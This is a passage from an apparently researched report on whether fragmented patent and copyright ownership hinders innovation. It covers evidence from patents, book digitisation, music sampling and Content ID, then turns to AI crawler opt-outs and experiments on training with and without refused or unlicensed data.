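The Digitopoly blog post *Do patents stifle cumulative innovation?* (2014) summarized the three studies as evidence that intellectual property might reduce follow-on innovation by 30% or more. It also reported a new paper on gene patents, Sampat and Williams's *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, whose full version (2019) pointed the other way. Sampat and Williams found that patented genes had attracted more interest than other genes even before they were patented, so a simple comparison would be misleading. They instead compared genes in successful patent applications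 with genes in failed ones, and separately used differences in leniency among patent examiners. Both methods suggested that, on average, gene patents had no important effect on later research or commercial investment.

Williams thus found a substantial effect from Celera's contracts and almost none from patents on the same kind of subject matter. A plausible explanation is that researchers could ignore a gene patent and hope that nobody noticed, but a company that wanted Celera's data had to sign Celera's agreement first.

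### Thickets and newcomers

Most of these comparisons concern one right at a time. Other economists tested whether fragmentation itself does harm by looking at industries where each product requires permission from many owners.

In *Don't Fence Me In* (2004), Rosemarie Ziedonis studied 67 American semiconductor firms between 1980 and 1994. Firms took out more patents of their own when the patents they drew on were more widely scattered among different owners, especially if they had invested heavily in factories. A chip maker that has built a factory can't easily redesign its process if a patent owner demands a fee. With a large stock of its own patents, it can offer to swap patent rights with anyone who threatens to sue.

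This is an expensive way to solve the problem, and it isn't open to everyone. Iain Cockburn, Megan MacGarvie and Elisabeth Müller found in *Patent Thickets, Licensing and Innovative Performance* (2010) that fragmentation was associated with weaker innovation among firms that had to buy licences. Firms that didn't buy licences did better where ownership was more fragmented, a contrast that an industry-wide average would have hidden. The size of a firm's own patent collection also made a difference.

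The harm from patent thickets is clearest for companies trying to enter a market. Cockburn and MacGarvie, in *Entry and Patenting in the Software Industry* (2011), followed 27 kinds of software from 1990 to 2004. Where the number of relevant patents was 10% higher, 3 to 8% fewer firms entered. Companies that had applied for relevant patents were more likely to enter.

Bronwyn Hall, Christian Helmers and Georg von Graevenitz obtained a similar result for British firms in *Technology Entry in the Presence of Patent Thickets*. They looked for groups of three companies, each with patents that could block the other two, and counted how often firms patented in a field for the first time. Fields with more of these groups had fewer newcomers, after allowing for how complex and promising the technology was. This deterred large newcomers as well as small ones. Firms can enter a market without patenting,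 so the study may exaggerate the loss. Still, it suggests that being new to a field is a handicap even for a well-funded company.

### The smartphone dispute

Smartphones should be the textbook case of royalty stacking. A phone has to follow technical standards such as 4G to connect to networks, and many companies own patents that anyone following those standards must use. These standard-essential patents are strict complements, like the red and green parking permits in Buchanan and Yoon's model.

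In *The Smartphone Royalty Stack* (2014), Ann Armstrong of Intel and two lawyers, Joseph Mueller and Timothy Syrett, added up the royalties that patent owners had asked for. They estimated that the total could exceed $120 on a $400 phone, almost as much as the parts cost. Intel sold phone chips, so it had an interest in low royalties.

Alexander Galetovic, Stephen Haber and Ross Levine looked for the effects of such charges in *An Empirical Examination of Patent Holdup* (2015). They reasoned that if patent owners were overcharging, prices should fall more slowly in industries that depend on standard-essential patents than in similar industries that don't. They used US price statistics adjusted for quality, so a phone that costs the same but does twice as much counts as cheaper. Products that relied on these patents had the fastest-falling prices in the US economy. Innovation in those industries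 also didn't speed up after *eBay v. MercExchange* weakened patent owners' legal position in 2006.

Galetovic, Haber and Lew Zaretzki later estimated that phone makers paid patent royalties of a little over 3% of the value of the phones sold. That was about a tenth of the share that Armstrong and her co-authors had calculated from patent owners' demands.

Economists who take royalty stacking seriously, including Shapiro, reply that falling prices can't settle the question. Electronics get cheaper quickly because chips improve, and nobody has observed how much faster phone prices would have fallen with lower royalties. The 3% figure is also incomplete, because large phone makers often pay one another partly by swapping licences, which doesn't appear as cash. A new company with no patents to swap has to pay in full.

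The reply is right that the price data don't show stacking to be harmless. But the data make the most pessimistic version of the theory hard to believe, since fragmented ownership didn't stop companies from making and improving phones. The dispute is also a reason to distrust estimates of AI licensing costs that multiply an asking price by a number of works. Phone makers paid far less than the sum of what owners asked for, and the students in Depoorter and Vanneste's experiments were also naming only their opening prices.

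### From patents to training data

A patent lawyer can read 500 applications and conclude that only 13 matter, because each application defines what it covers. A developer can't narrow down a billion web pages this way, because copying any protected page requires permission or an exception, whatever the page is about. Unlike patents, copyrights needn't be registered and, as Crouch noted, they last for generations. If drug companies found seven licences hard to manage, the experience with patents gives no reason to expect that developers could manage individual licences with a million authors.

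A single patent can do more damage than the rights to a single web page, however, because a developer can leave out nearly any page. The patent evidence is therefore most relevant to rights that a developer can't avoid, such as the several claims on one song, and much less relevant to the open web.

The disadvantage for newcomers may be greater in AI. Chip makers could build up patents and trade them, but bloggers and novelists have no use for a developer's patents. A large developer can offer a publisher money or a place in a popular product, while a start-up has less to offer.

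Like laboratories that quietly used patented inventions without a license, AI developers copied training data without first getting permission. They often published no list of what they had copied, and for years few owners objected. During those years, the lack of stalled projects was not evidence that the rights were easy to clear.

Infringing a patent can suddenly become expensive. The biotechnology company CellPro made a machine for separating stem cells from bone marrow. Baxter, which held the rights to a Johns Hopkins University patent on antibodies that recognise those cells, offered CellPro a licence for $750,000 plus a 16% royalty. CellPro's lawyers thought the patent was probably invalid, so it refused and went ahead without a licence. A jury agreed with CellPro, but the judge reopened the case and ruled for Baxter. CellPro had to pay $7.6 million in damages and $8 million in legal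 fees, and went bankrupt.

Patent owners rarely sue over small uses because each case costs more than it would bring in. In the United States, statutory damages and class actions can make suits over small uses worthwhile for owners of registered copyrights, as *Bartz v. Anthropic* showed. Anthropic could pay that settlement and stay in business, but a company of CellPro's size could not.

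## What happened when other mass uses of copyrighted works needed many permissions?

Earlier mass uses of copyrighted works are closer precedents for AI training than patents are. Since the 1980s, musicians have built songs from pieces of other people's records, libraries have tried to put millions of books online, and people have uploaded videos containing music they didn't own. All of them needed more permissions than they could easily request one at a time.

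### Four hours a book

Libraries soon ran into orphan works, which for them were books still in copyright whose owners they couldn't trace. These used to be rarer under American law because owners had to renew a copyright after 28 years or lose it. A 1961 study by the Copyright Office found that they renewed only 7% of books. Books published since 1964 need no renewal, so a book can stay in copyright for decades after its owner has lost interest in it. No register reliably shows who owns a book's copyright today. Publishers merge or close, and rights often return to the author when a book goes out of print.

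Between 1999 and 2005, librarians at Carnegie Mellon University ran three projects in which they asked for permission to put books online for free. Denise Troll Covey reported the results in a 2005 study for the Digital Library Federation.

| Project | How the librarians asked | Owners sought | Titles cleared | Cost per title cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the library's books | A separate letter for each title | 209 | 66 of 277 | About $200 |
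| A collection of rare books | Mostly one letter per owner, then calls and emails | 104 | 178 of 284 | $78 |
| The Million Book Project | One request for all of a publisher's out-of-print books | 364 | About 52,900 | $0.69 |

The cost figures include wages, postage and phone calls but not legal advice or managers' time, so the true costs were higher. The $200 is a rough estimate Troll Covey made afterwards. In the random sample, the librarians never found a fifth of the publishers, and those that agreed took an average of 101 days to do so.

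The cost fell to 69 cents because the Million Book Project let publishers choose what to offer. The bibliography that guided the project listed only 26 titles from the National Academies Press, but the press offered about 3,400. But the librarians couldn't count on getting a particular book this way, and they mostly gave up when rights had gone back to the authors. Lobbyists for the American Library Association told Troll Covey that 69 cents would not persuade Congress that permissions cost too much, but that $78 might. Almost any book will do for the developer of a general AI model, which puts it nearer to the 69-cent case than a historian who wants to train a model on every surviving memoir of one war, whose position is nearer to the $78 case.

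The reason publishers gave most often for refusing was that they had no staff to check which rights they still held. Many kept those records in paper files. Publishers also feared losing sales, but greed explains few of the refusals. Authors were more willing. For $2.50 each, a registry found addresses for about half of 25 authors or estates, and 94% of the authors who replied gave permission. But an author usually had only one or two books to offer, so the project went back to writing to publishers. Deals that both sides would have welcomed didn't happen because they were too small to be worth arranging.

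The British Library ran a similar test on 140 books, ten from each decade between 1870 and 2010. *Seeking New Landscapes* (Stratton, 2011) reports that checking a book's copyright status, tracing its owners and asking them for permission took four hours on average. At that rate, one researcher would need more than 1,000 years to clear 500,000 books. Of the books for which the library sought permission, owners granted it for 17%, refused it for 26% and didn't reply about another 26%. The library had no contact details for the remaining 31%.

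Of the books that were or might be in copyright, 43% were orphans. About half of the orphans were self-published, which suggests that rights holders may also be hard to find on the web, where most writers publish their own work. The sample is small, and the library had an interest in showing that the rules were unworkable. But the results are close to those of Carnegie Mellon's random sample, where the librarians cleared 24% of the titles.

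The study also tried ARROW, a European system that automatically searches library catalogues and rights databases. Staff needed less than five minutes per title to upload the records and check the results, which matched the manual search in 92% of cases. That would cut the thousand years to about 22. But ARROW only speeds up the search, and someone still has to persuade the owners to give permission.

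Libraries that wouldn't copy without permission could limit themselves to older books. The British Library and Google, for example, agreed to digitise 250,000 volumes from 1700 to 1870, all out of copyright (Creative Bloq's *British Library digitises 250,000 books*).

### Google Books

Google worked with several American research libraries to scan books without first asking copyright owners, leaving them to object. It announced the project in 2004 and had copied more than 12 million books by 2011, millions of them still in copyright, according to Judge Chin (2011) in *The Authors Guild et al. v. Google Inc*. Users could search the full text but saw only "snippets", a few lines around the search term. Authors and publishers sued in 2005.

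In October 2008, the two sides proposed a settlement under which Google would pay $125 million. In return, it could go beyond search, showing up to 20% of a book's pages and selling access to the rest (Jurist's *Federal judge rejects Google Books settlement* (2011)). Under a revised version in 2009, Google needed permission to display a book that was in print, but could sell an out-of-print book unless the owner told it to stop. Owners would receive 63% of the revenue. A new registry would look for missing owners and hold their money, and after ten years it could give unclaimed money to literary charities.

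The plan depended on the American rule that a class action settlement binds every class member who doesn't opt out. A few plaintiffs could therefore have licensed millions of books on behalf of people who had never heard of the case. The settlement would in effect have been a private solution to the orphan works problem.

Judge Denny Chin rejected the Google Books settlement on 22 March 2011. About 6,800 copyright owners had opted out, and most of the roughly 500 submissions to the court objected. Chin thought that a lawsuit about snippets couldn't be settled by letting Google sell whole books. He was also troubled that owners who did nothing would lose control of their work. He held that Congress, not private parties, should decide who looks after orphan works. Congress had considered bills on the subject in 2006 and 2008 but passed neither.

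The settlement was meant to overcome fragmented ownership, but Chin also feared that it would give Google "a de facto monopoly over unclaimed works". A rival that copied the same orphan books would still risk statutory damages, and it couldn't buy a licence from owners nobody could find. The Justice Department warned that only Google would then be able to sell libraries a comprehensive collection. Microsoft's lawyer complained that other companies had gone through the costly process of asking permission while Google took a shortcut.

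One objector's grandfather published his own memoir, *Dust and Snow*, in 1988. Google would probably have classed the book as an orphan, but the family knew that his three daughters owned the copyright. A searcher can't tell a book with no owner from one whose owner is hard to find. The University of Michigan ran into this problem later in 2011, when it published a list of supposed orphans that it planned to release online. The Authors Guild quickly traced several of the authors, and the university suspended the plan.

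Chin urged the parties to cover only owners who opted in, which would have resolved most of his objections but excluded all the orphan works. They never agreed on a new class settlement. In 2013 he ruled that scanning the books and showing snippets was fair use, and in October 2015 the appeal court in New York agreed. By then Google had scanned more than 20 million books. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, *Authors Guild, Inc. v. Google Inc*, the court accepted that search might cost authors some sales but thought the snippets too short and disjointed to replace a book.

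Fair use let Google search the books without permission, but it didn't let the general public read them. Books whose rights were never cleared are still in the database, where readers can find a sentence but usually can't read on. The libraries also kept copies, and in 2008 thirteen universities announced a shared repository for them, according to Judge Parker's opinion in *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust*. In 2014 the court allowed the repository to offer full-text search and to give complete books to people whose disabilities prevent them from reading print. Other readers who want an uncleared book have to find a printed copy.

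Google may since have used the scans to train AI. In July 2026, the publishers Hachette, Elsevier and Cengage and the novelist Scott Turow sued Google over the training of its Gemini models (Katz (2026), in *Hachette, Scott Turow Sue Google for Using Books to Train AI*). They allege that Google trained on works it had received for search and sale through Google Books, Play Books and Google Scholar. No court had ruled on the claims when Search Engine Journal's *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini* appeared that month. The 2015 ruling doesn't settle the claims, because it excused copying for a tool that gave people information about books, and a chatbot may use books differently.

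### Sampling

Musicians who sampled old records got no such exception. A sample is a piece of an existing recording that a producer copies into a new one, and clearing it takes at least two permissions, one for the recording and one for the song. In the late 1980s, hip-hop groups such as Public Enemy and the Beastie Boys built albums from dozens of samples, many of them uncleared.

In 1991 the publisher of Gilbert O'Sullivan's "Alone Again (Naturally)" sued over a sample on an album by the rapper Biz Markie. Biz Markie's representatives had asked for permission but released the album before getting it. Judge Kevin Duffy treated the request as evidence that they knew they needed a licence. He opened his ruling with "Thou shalt not steal", stopped sales of the record and referred the case to prosecutors. In *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* (2005), a federal appeals court in Cincinnati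 held that even a two-second guitar chord, altered and looped, required permission. Another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, disagreed in 2016 in a case about a fraction of a second of horns in Madonna's "Vogue", but by then record companies had long cleared samples routinely.

Kembrew McLeod and Peter DiCola estimated the cost of this system in their book *Creative License* (2011) by applying typical modern licence fees to the samples on two albums from the earlier period. Public Enemy would have lost about $4.47 on every copy of *Fear of a Black Planet*, and the Beastie Boys about $7.87 on every copy of *Paul's Boutique*, or nearly $20 million on 2.5 million copies. Like the sums of phone royalties, these figures are calculated from going rates, and nobody paid them. A band facing such fees would have bargained, or dropped the most expensive samples and made a different album.

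Sampling also shows what an owner can demand once a song is finished. The Verve licensed an orchestral recording of a Rolling Stones song for "Bitter Sweet Symphony" (1997), but had no agreement with Allen Klein's company, which controlled the song itself. With the track already a hit, the band gave up all of its songwriting royalties. Mick Jagger and Keith Richards returned the rights in 2019.

Chuck D and Hank Shocklee of Public Enemy told McLeod that a tiny fragment could cost as much as a long loop, so it no longer made sense to build a track from many fragments. Some producers hired musicians to replay the old tune, which requires permission for the song but not the recording. Jay-Z and Kanye West could afford to put Otis Redding's voice on "Otis" (2011). Girl Talk, who lacked that kind of budget, gave away an album with more than 350 uncleared samples in 2010, and nobody sued him. De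 La Soul's *3 Feet High and Rising* (1989) reached streaming services only in 2023, partly because the old clearances were written without digital sales in mind.

Fashion and new equipment also changed hip-hop, and nobody knows how many songs went unmade. Sampling is still the clearest anticommons of the three cases. A finished track needs every permission, any owner can refuse, and the style that needed the most permissions largely disappeared from commercial albums. Owners may have lost out too. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, cites research showing that samples increase sales of the original works.

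### Content ID

YouTube handled far more uses than either the libraries or the record companies. American law generally protects a site that hosts users' uploads if it removes infringing material when an owner complains. Owners therefore had to search YouTube for their own work and report each copy. In 2007 the company introduced Content ID, which automated most of this work.

An owner gives YouTube a reference copy of a song or film. The software makes a digital fingerprint of it and compares that with every new upload. If part of a video matches, the system follows the owner's standing instruction to block the video, track its audience or collect money from its advertisements, so the owner and the uploader do not have to negotiate.

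Peukert reports that by 2021 the system had processed hundreds of millions of claims, and that owners had chosen to take the money in more than 90% of them. He also cites studies in which user-made videos increased music sales and streams for most rights holders. Owners who might have refused a stranger's request for permission accepted payment when it took them no effort.

YouTube generally reserves Content ID for companies with large catalogues, so a photographer or small band usually has to report copies by hand. Peukert notes a worry that such systems favour large rights holders and leave copyright enforcement to private companies. The software can recognise a match, but it can't determine whether the claimant owns the work or whether a clip in a review is fair use. In 2018 a musician who had uploaded ten hours of white noise received five copyright claims on it. Two men in Arizona collected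 more than $20 million by claiming other people's songs.

The method also depends on conditions that AI training lacks. YouTube controls the site where the copying happens, and a song used in a video is still recognizable. A model's answer rarely matches any one source, so software usually can't identify from the output whom to pay. A developer could compare its dataset with reference copies before training, but the owners would have to supply those copies, and most people who write posts and reviews never would.

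### Who had to act first

| Use | Who had to act | How it went ahead | What remained blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching scanned books | Nobody, after 2015 | A court found fair use | Reading uncleared books in full |
| Selling orphan books online | The seller | It didn't, because the judge rejected the settlement | Millions of out-of-print books |
| Sampling on commercial records | The musician | One licence at a time | Albums made from dozens of samples |
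| Music in YouTube videos | The owner, once | Content ID | Videos whose music the owner chose to block |

Asking owners one by one never worked on a large scale. The Million Book Project came closest because it did not need particular books. Google's search tool avoided individual requests altogether, and YouTube put the burden on owners, who had to register before they could be paid. Collecting societies' licences mostly covered performances, so they did not help samplers or libraries.

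The sampling case is more relevant to models that must learn from particular recordings than to general training. None of the three systems paid the owners of orphan works. Google's search pays nobody for snippets, a sampler can't buy a licence from an owner who can't be found, and Content ID pays only owners who register. The rejected settlement would have set money aside for owners of orphan works.

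## Have rights claims taken data out of use or made models worse?

Many websites began refusing AI crawlers in mid-2023, when OpenAI and Google published crawler names that site owners could list in robots.txt to keep their pages out of training. Researchers can now count how much text owners have tried to withdraw. They can also test most directly whether the withdrawal makes models worse by training one model with that text and another without it.

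### How much text have owners withdrawn?

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) used archived copies of about 14,000 websites to track changes in robots.txt files and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. The sites were sources for C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public text collections drawn from Common Crawl. The share of tokens in these collections that came from sites completely shutting out at least one AI organisation rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5 to 7% in April 2024. In the year to April 2024, the share rose from under 3% to between 20 and 33% among the largest sites, and from 3% to nearly 45% among large news sites.

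These figures overstate what any one developer lost, because a site counted as restricted if it barred even one organisation. The sites that barred OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens in C4's largest sources, compared with 9.8% for those that barred Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for those that barred Meta's. Common Crawl also still had its earlier copies of the text, because a new line in robots.txt only gives crawlers instructions for future visits.

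Terms of service were stricter. About 45% of C4's tokens came from sites whose terms restricted crawling or AI use, but Longpre and colleagues note that most crawlers ignore such terms.

More recent counts vary widely with the choice of sites. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked the 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains that Common Crawl had recorded and that still responded in October 2026. Only 1.3% carried a signal refusing AI training, but the share was 31% among German sites in the world's 10,000 most popular.

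News publishers block AI crawlers most often. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that 79% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites blocked at least one training crawler in January 2026. Two years earlier, 61 of 106 had blocked some kind of AI crawler. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, reports that half of a wider group of about 500 publishers block no AI crawlers. *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), from Zyte, a company that sells web scraping, found that many popular sites block AI crawlers only because they ban all bots.

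| Sites counted | Date | Share refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 million sites in five EU countries (Lawenda) | October 2026 | 1.3% |
| Top landing pages (Zyte) | 2026 | 12.7% name an AI crawler; another 27.2% bar all bots |
| German sites in the global top 10,000 (Lawenda) | October 2026 | 31% |
| About 500 publishers (IPTC) | 2026 | 49% |
| Almost 100 of the biggest UK and US news sites (Tobitt) | January 2026 | 79% |

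The lowest figure is probably too low because sites that block Common Crawl rarely appear on lists taken from it. Lawenda therefore also drew 10,000 names at random from the register of Slovak domains, and 4.3% of the working sites in that sample refused, compared with 2.9% on the Slovak list. Sites can also block crawlers without using robots.txt. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, now blocks training crawlers by default on pages with advertisements. The default has applied to newly added domains since 15 September 2026, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026).

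Lawenda also worked out who wrote each refusal. In the Czech Republic, 78% came from a single template from Shoptet, a company that runs online shops for small merchants. In August or September 2026, Shoptet added a line refusing AI training, which merchants could remove if they disagreed. Without that template, the Czech refusal rate would fall from 3.8% to 0.8%. Where a hosting company or similar service leaves the choice to site owners, at most 2.1% of owners turn the refusal on.

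This is very different from many owners each exercising a veto, and losing the product pages of small shops would probably do little harm to a general model.

### Do the crawlers obey?

These refusals withdraw data only if crawlers obey robots.txt. TollBit, which has an interest in the matter because it charges bots for access to publishers' pages, says that crawlers increasingly ignore the file. Its *State of the AI Bots* reported that 13% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, and Digiday reports that TollBit's figure for the last quarter was 30%.

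But those totals mix training crawlers with page fetchers, which load pages to answer a chatbot user's question. OpenAI's documentation says robots.txt may not apply to its fetcher, since a person made the request. PPC Land reports that in the first half of 2026, about 15% of AI page fetchers on European sites reached pages the sites had disallowed. OpenAI's fetcher did so on nearly half of the sites that had named it.

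Training crawlers from the best-known organisations seem to follow sites' instructions more reliably. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl did so. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) describes other tests in which compliance among AI bots was only moderate, partly because some bots impersonate others. A refusal therefore probably keeps a site's new pages out of the crawls that the large American developers run themselves, but it doesn't stop a developer from using old archives or buying copies from someone else.

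### What does a developer lose by obeying?

To measure the loss, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, 2025) took FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value, and removed every page from sites that barred AI crawlers in January 2025. This cut the collection by 8%. The rule was stricter than Common Crawl's, because it also removed pages collected years before the site objected.

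The team then trained two models of 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, one from the full collection and the other from the reduced collection. On ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the full-collection model averaged 42.5% and the reduced-collection model 42.8%. That small lead comes from one test, Winogrande, on which the reduced-collection model scored 5.3 points higher. On each of the other nine, the two models were within 1.4 points of each other.

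The researchers next removed all pages from 1,158 news publishers, whether or not the publishers had objected. This took out another 4% of the tokens, and the average was 42.6%. Scores did not drop even on questions about recent events and politics. One reason is that other sites republish the news. In the full collection, 0.35% of documents shared a run of 50 tokens with a page from the *New York Times*, which had objected, and 0.27% still did after the filtering.

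The model that respected opt-outs was worse at answering questions about facts from tables and lists, and at spotting deliberately falsified statements. The clearest loss was in medicine, in a second experiment. The team took a model that had respected opt-outs for its first 1.6 trillion tokens of training and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without the medical pages that had opted out. It scored 63.0% with those pages and 61.4% without them on PubMedQA, a test about biomedical research papers, and 46.9% and 44.5% on a set of public health and science questions. A model at an earlier stage of training showed no consistent benefit from the pages.

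These are small models, and Fan and colleagues say they don't know whether the gap would be the same in larger ones. A larger model can retain more rare facts, so it might lose more when the pages containing them are excluded. The experiment also reflects the refusals in place in January 2025.

Apertus, a Swiss model, is the main example of the same policy on a large scale. EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They also applied later refusals to pages collected earlier, and still found 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages, about as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 3. They reported results close to the best among models with fully public training data. No matching model was trained with the refused pages included, so the exact effect of the refusals on performance can't be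 measured, but they left enough text for a training run of that size.

### What if developers need permission first?

Most web pages carry no licence, so a developer that needs permission in advance loses much more text than one that only has to respect refusals.

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, collected eight terabytes of text that was either out of copyright or under a licence allowing anyone to use it for any purpose. The text came from 30 sources, including research papers, American government documents, old books, software code and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. To find usable web pages, the team searched 52 Common Crawl releases for Creative Commons markers and checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand, because a marker may apply to only one photograph on a page. They left out collections whose licence labels they didn't trust. At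 roughly four bytes per token, eight terabytes is about two trillion tokens, or about a seventh of what Llama 3 was trained on.

The team trained two seven-billion-weight models on this text, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. Both performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing. But the Llama models were from 2023, and developers had since become much better at picking useful pages out of the web.

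Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *open-sci-ref-0.02*. They trained models of up to 1.7 billion weights on nine datasets, changing only the data, and averaged the scores on 11 tests. At every size, models trained on the Common Pile's training text scored lower than those trained on any of the carefully selected web collections with mixed or unspecified licences. So did models trained on the English part of Common Corpus, an openly licensed collection of 7.4 terabytes in many languages.

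A third dataset, MixtureVitae, did better. It combines openly licensed text with material its creators consider low-risk, and adds large amounts of mathematics, code and worked reasoning, much of it written by other models. At the largest size it nearly matched FineWeb-Edu's average. But its advantage came from two tests that favour such material, and on the other nine FineWeb-Edu led by 0.64 to 0.59. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that licensing status alone doesn't predict how well a dataset performs. Part of the remaining gap may also come from selection rather than writing quality, since FineWeb-Edu could take the best pages from the entire web, while a dataset limited to open licences has to keep most of what is available.

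| What the developer leaves out | Experiment | With the rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that refuse | 1.5 billion weights, 100 billion tokens (Fan and colleagues) | 42.8% | 42.5% |
| Those sites and all news publishers | Same | 42.6% | 42.5% |
| Refusing medical sites | 1.5 billion weights, 1.7 trillion tokens; PubMedQA only | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| Text without an open licence, replaced partly by synthetic text | 1.7 billion weights, 300 billion tokens; nine of 11 tests (Nezhurina and colleagues) | 0.59 | 0.64 |

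The leading commercial models of December 2026 are far more capable than any model in these experiments, including Apertus. That gap can't be used to measure how much respecting rights weakens a model, because commercial developers also spend vastly more on computing and on later stages of training. Pairs of models that differ only in their training data provide better evidence, but so far researchers have published such comparisons only for small models.

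These results fit the argument in Lutes that the law's default rule determines what happens to most small works. General models get almost no worse under an opt-out rule, but measurably worse when developers need permission first.

### Images, music, science and smaller languages

General English text is the easiest case, because one page can often replace another. Images seem harder. Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert (2025), in *AI needs better data than the law allows*, found that fewer than 0.01% of the images in LAION-5B had a clear licence for unrestricted use. An earlier version of the study, as Peukert, Dalaud and Shcherbakov describe it, compared the subset with known licences or owners against the whole dataset to estimate how the mix of things depicted would change. Keeping only clearly licensed images introduced severe bias, while an opt-out distorted the collection less.

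The 0.01% amounts to about half a million pictures, but far more free pictures exist. LAION-5B's licence information is so patchy that filtering by licence discards free images along with the rest. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a collection of 12.4 million images, all in the public domain or under an equivalent dedication, and lists another collection of 70 million under Creative Commons licences. In 2023, Aaron Gokaslan and colleagues trained an image generator called CommonCanvas on about 70 million Creative Commons pictures, and people rated its images about equal to those of Stable Diffusion 2. However, Stable Diffusion 2 is now old, and a public-domain collection will always be short of pictures of recent products, buildings and faces.

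Freely licensed music is scarcer. Stability AI trained Stable Audio Open, released in 2024, on about 486,000 freely licensed recordings, but fewer than 14,000 came from a music archive and the rest came from a library of sounds. The company said the model was better at sound effects than at music and couldn't produce realistic singing. The shortage of free music limited the open model, but Stability avoided this with its commercial music generator by licensing more than 800,000 files from a single music library.

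In science the obstacle is often a publisher's contract or paywall. Huang and Liu (2026), in *Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models*, argue that models for researchers need complete, current articles and that copyright makes these too hard to use. They offer no experiment, but the medical result in Fan and colleagues' study gives their argument some support. Adding back a few large sites whose owners a developer could easily identify produced a gain of around two points.

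A more telling example is a small model for interpreting scientific evidence that its developer trained but kept private. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) explains that 1,226 of the training articles had restrictive licences or none, and the developer couldn't establish whether the law allowed an open release of weights trained on them. The developer instead released a second version, fine-tuned only on the permissively licensed articles. The rights hadn't prevented training on the 1,226 articles, but they did keep other people from using the resulting model.

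Languages with few speakers have less text to spare. *The German Commons* (Schweter and Genêt, 2025) collects 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, about 1% of the amount Llama 3 used, even though German is one of the better-supplied languages. Schweter and Genêt consider it infeasible to get consent from authors across the whole web. In smaller languages, a single company's default settings may matter. Lawenda points out that the settings of a few platforms help determine how much Czech, Slovak and Hungarian text stays available for training, but doesn't measure the effect on any model.

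*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil model, describes a different problem, which was conflicting and restrictive licence terms. A Tamil translation of a well-known instruction dataset carried a licence permitting commercial use, while the licence on the English original did not permit it. Two programs that the team used to read scanned pages came with terms restricting the use of their output for training, though that output made up less than 1% of the tokens at each stage where the team used it. The developers trained on all of this material anyway. They took the position that a model is not a copy or adaptation of its dataset, but acknowledged that the law hadn't settled the point. Biomedical laboratories had similarly gone ahead with their work despite patents.

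*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a study funded by Meta, estimates the EU-wide cost of these restrictions and identifies the anticommons as the danger. By its estimates, unrestricted mining could add €1.2 trillion to the EU's output by 2035, the opt-out forgoes €258 billion of this, and a rule requiring permission in advance would cost another €942 billion. The €942 billion figure assumes that a licensing rule would substantially slow AI development, which is the point in dispute. The €258 billion figure is hard to reconcile with experiments in which models trained in compliance with opt-outs did as well on general tests as models trained without regard to them.

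### Use without permission

Copyright did not block access to the data needed to train the leading models. *MixtureVitae* (2025) states that the vast majority of strong models learned from web scrapes that mix free and copyrighted material without permission. Huang and Liu quote OpenAI's admission that nobody could build the leading models of the day "without using copyrighted materials". Developers used books, news and pictures on an enormous scale, and a resource used that heavily isn't an anticommons, however many owners it has.

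This accurately describes the past decade, and it refutes any claim that fragmented rights have already held back the largest models. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if owners could enforce their rights, because developers mostly never asked them for permission. OpenAI's statement doesn't settle that question either, because it is about training without any copyrighted material. Almost everything recent on the web is copyrighted, so that rule would exclude far more data than leaving out only the owners who object.

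Rights claims have had a clearer effect on people who publish their training data. Kandpal and colleagues note that copyright complaints forced the removal of an earlier public dataset, the Pile, and that unlicensed text makes it hard for researchers to share their training data. A company that doesn't publish its data avoids this problem unless a lawsuit forces disclosure. The law has thus discouraged developers from sharing data more than from using it.

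A few developers do limit the data they use because of rights concerns. In interviews for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), someone working on a large language model said that the team accepted only data with permissive licences or explicit contracts, and that "the impossibility of knowing what is legal data" could paralyse the system. This is one interview, and it concerns uncertainty about the law at least as much as the number of owners.

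### Do developers still need the web as much?

Developers have two ways to rely less on other people's writing. One is synthetic data, which is text that one model generates to train another. The other is reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems and programming exercises. The model attempts each task many times, a program grades the answers, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones. This requires problems and a lot of computing, but hardly any new prose.

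MixtureVitae's results suggest that synthetic text can replace some of the missing web pages, at least for performance on reasoning tests. But producing synthetic text still requires original material. Cooper and colleagues warn that synthetic data is only as good as the real data behind it, and that models trained repeatedly on model output can drift and lose quality. Reinforcement learning also depends on pre-training, where the model first learns language and facts. Leading developers reveal too little about their methods for outsiders to measure how much the value of web text has fallen as of 2026. It has probably fallen most for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, and least for obscure facts.

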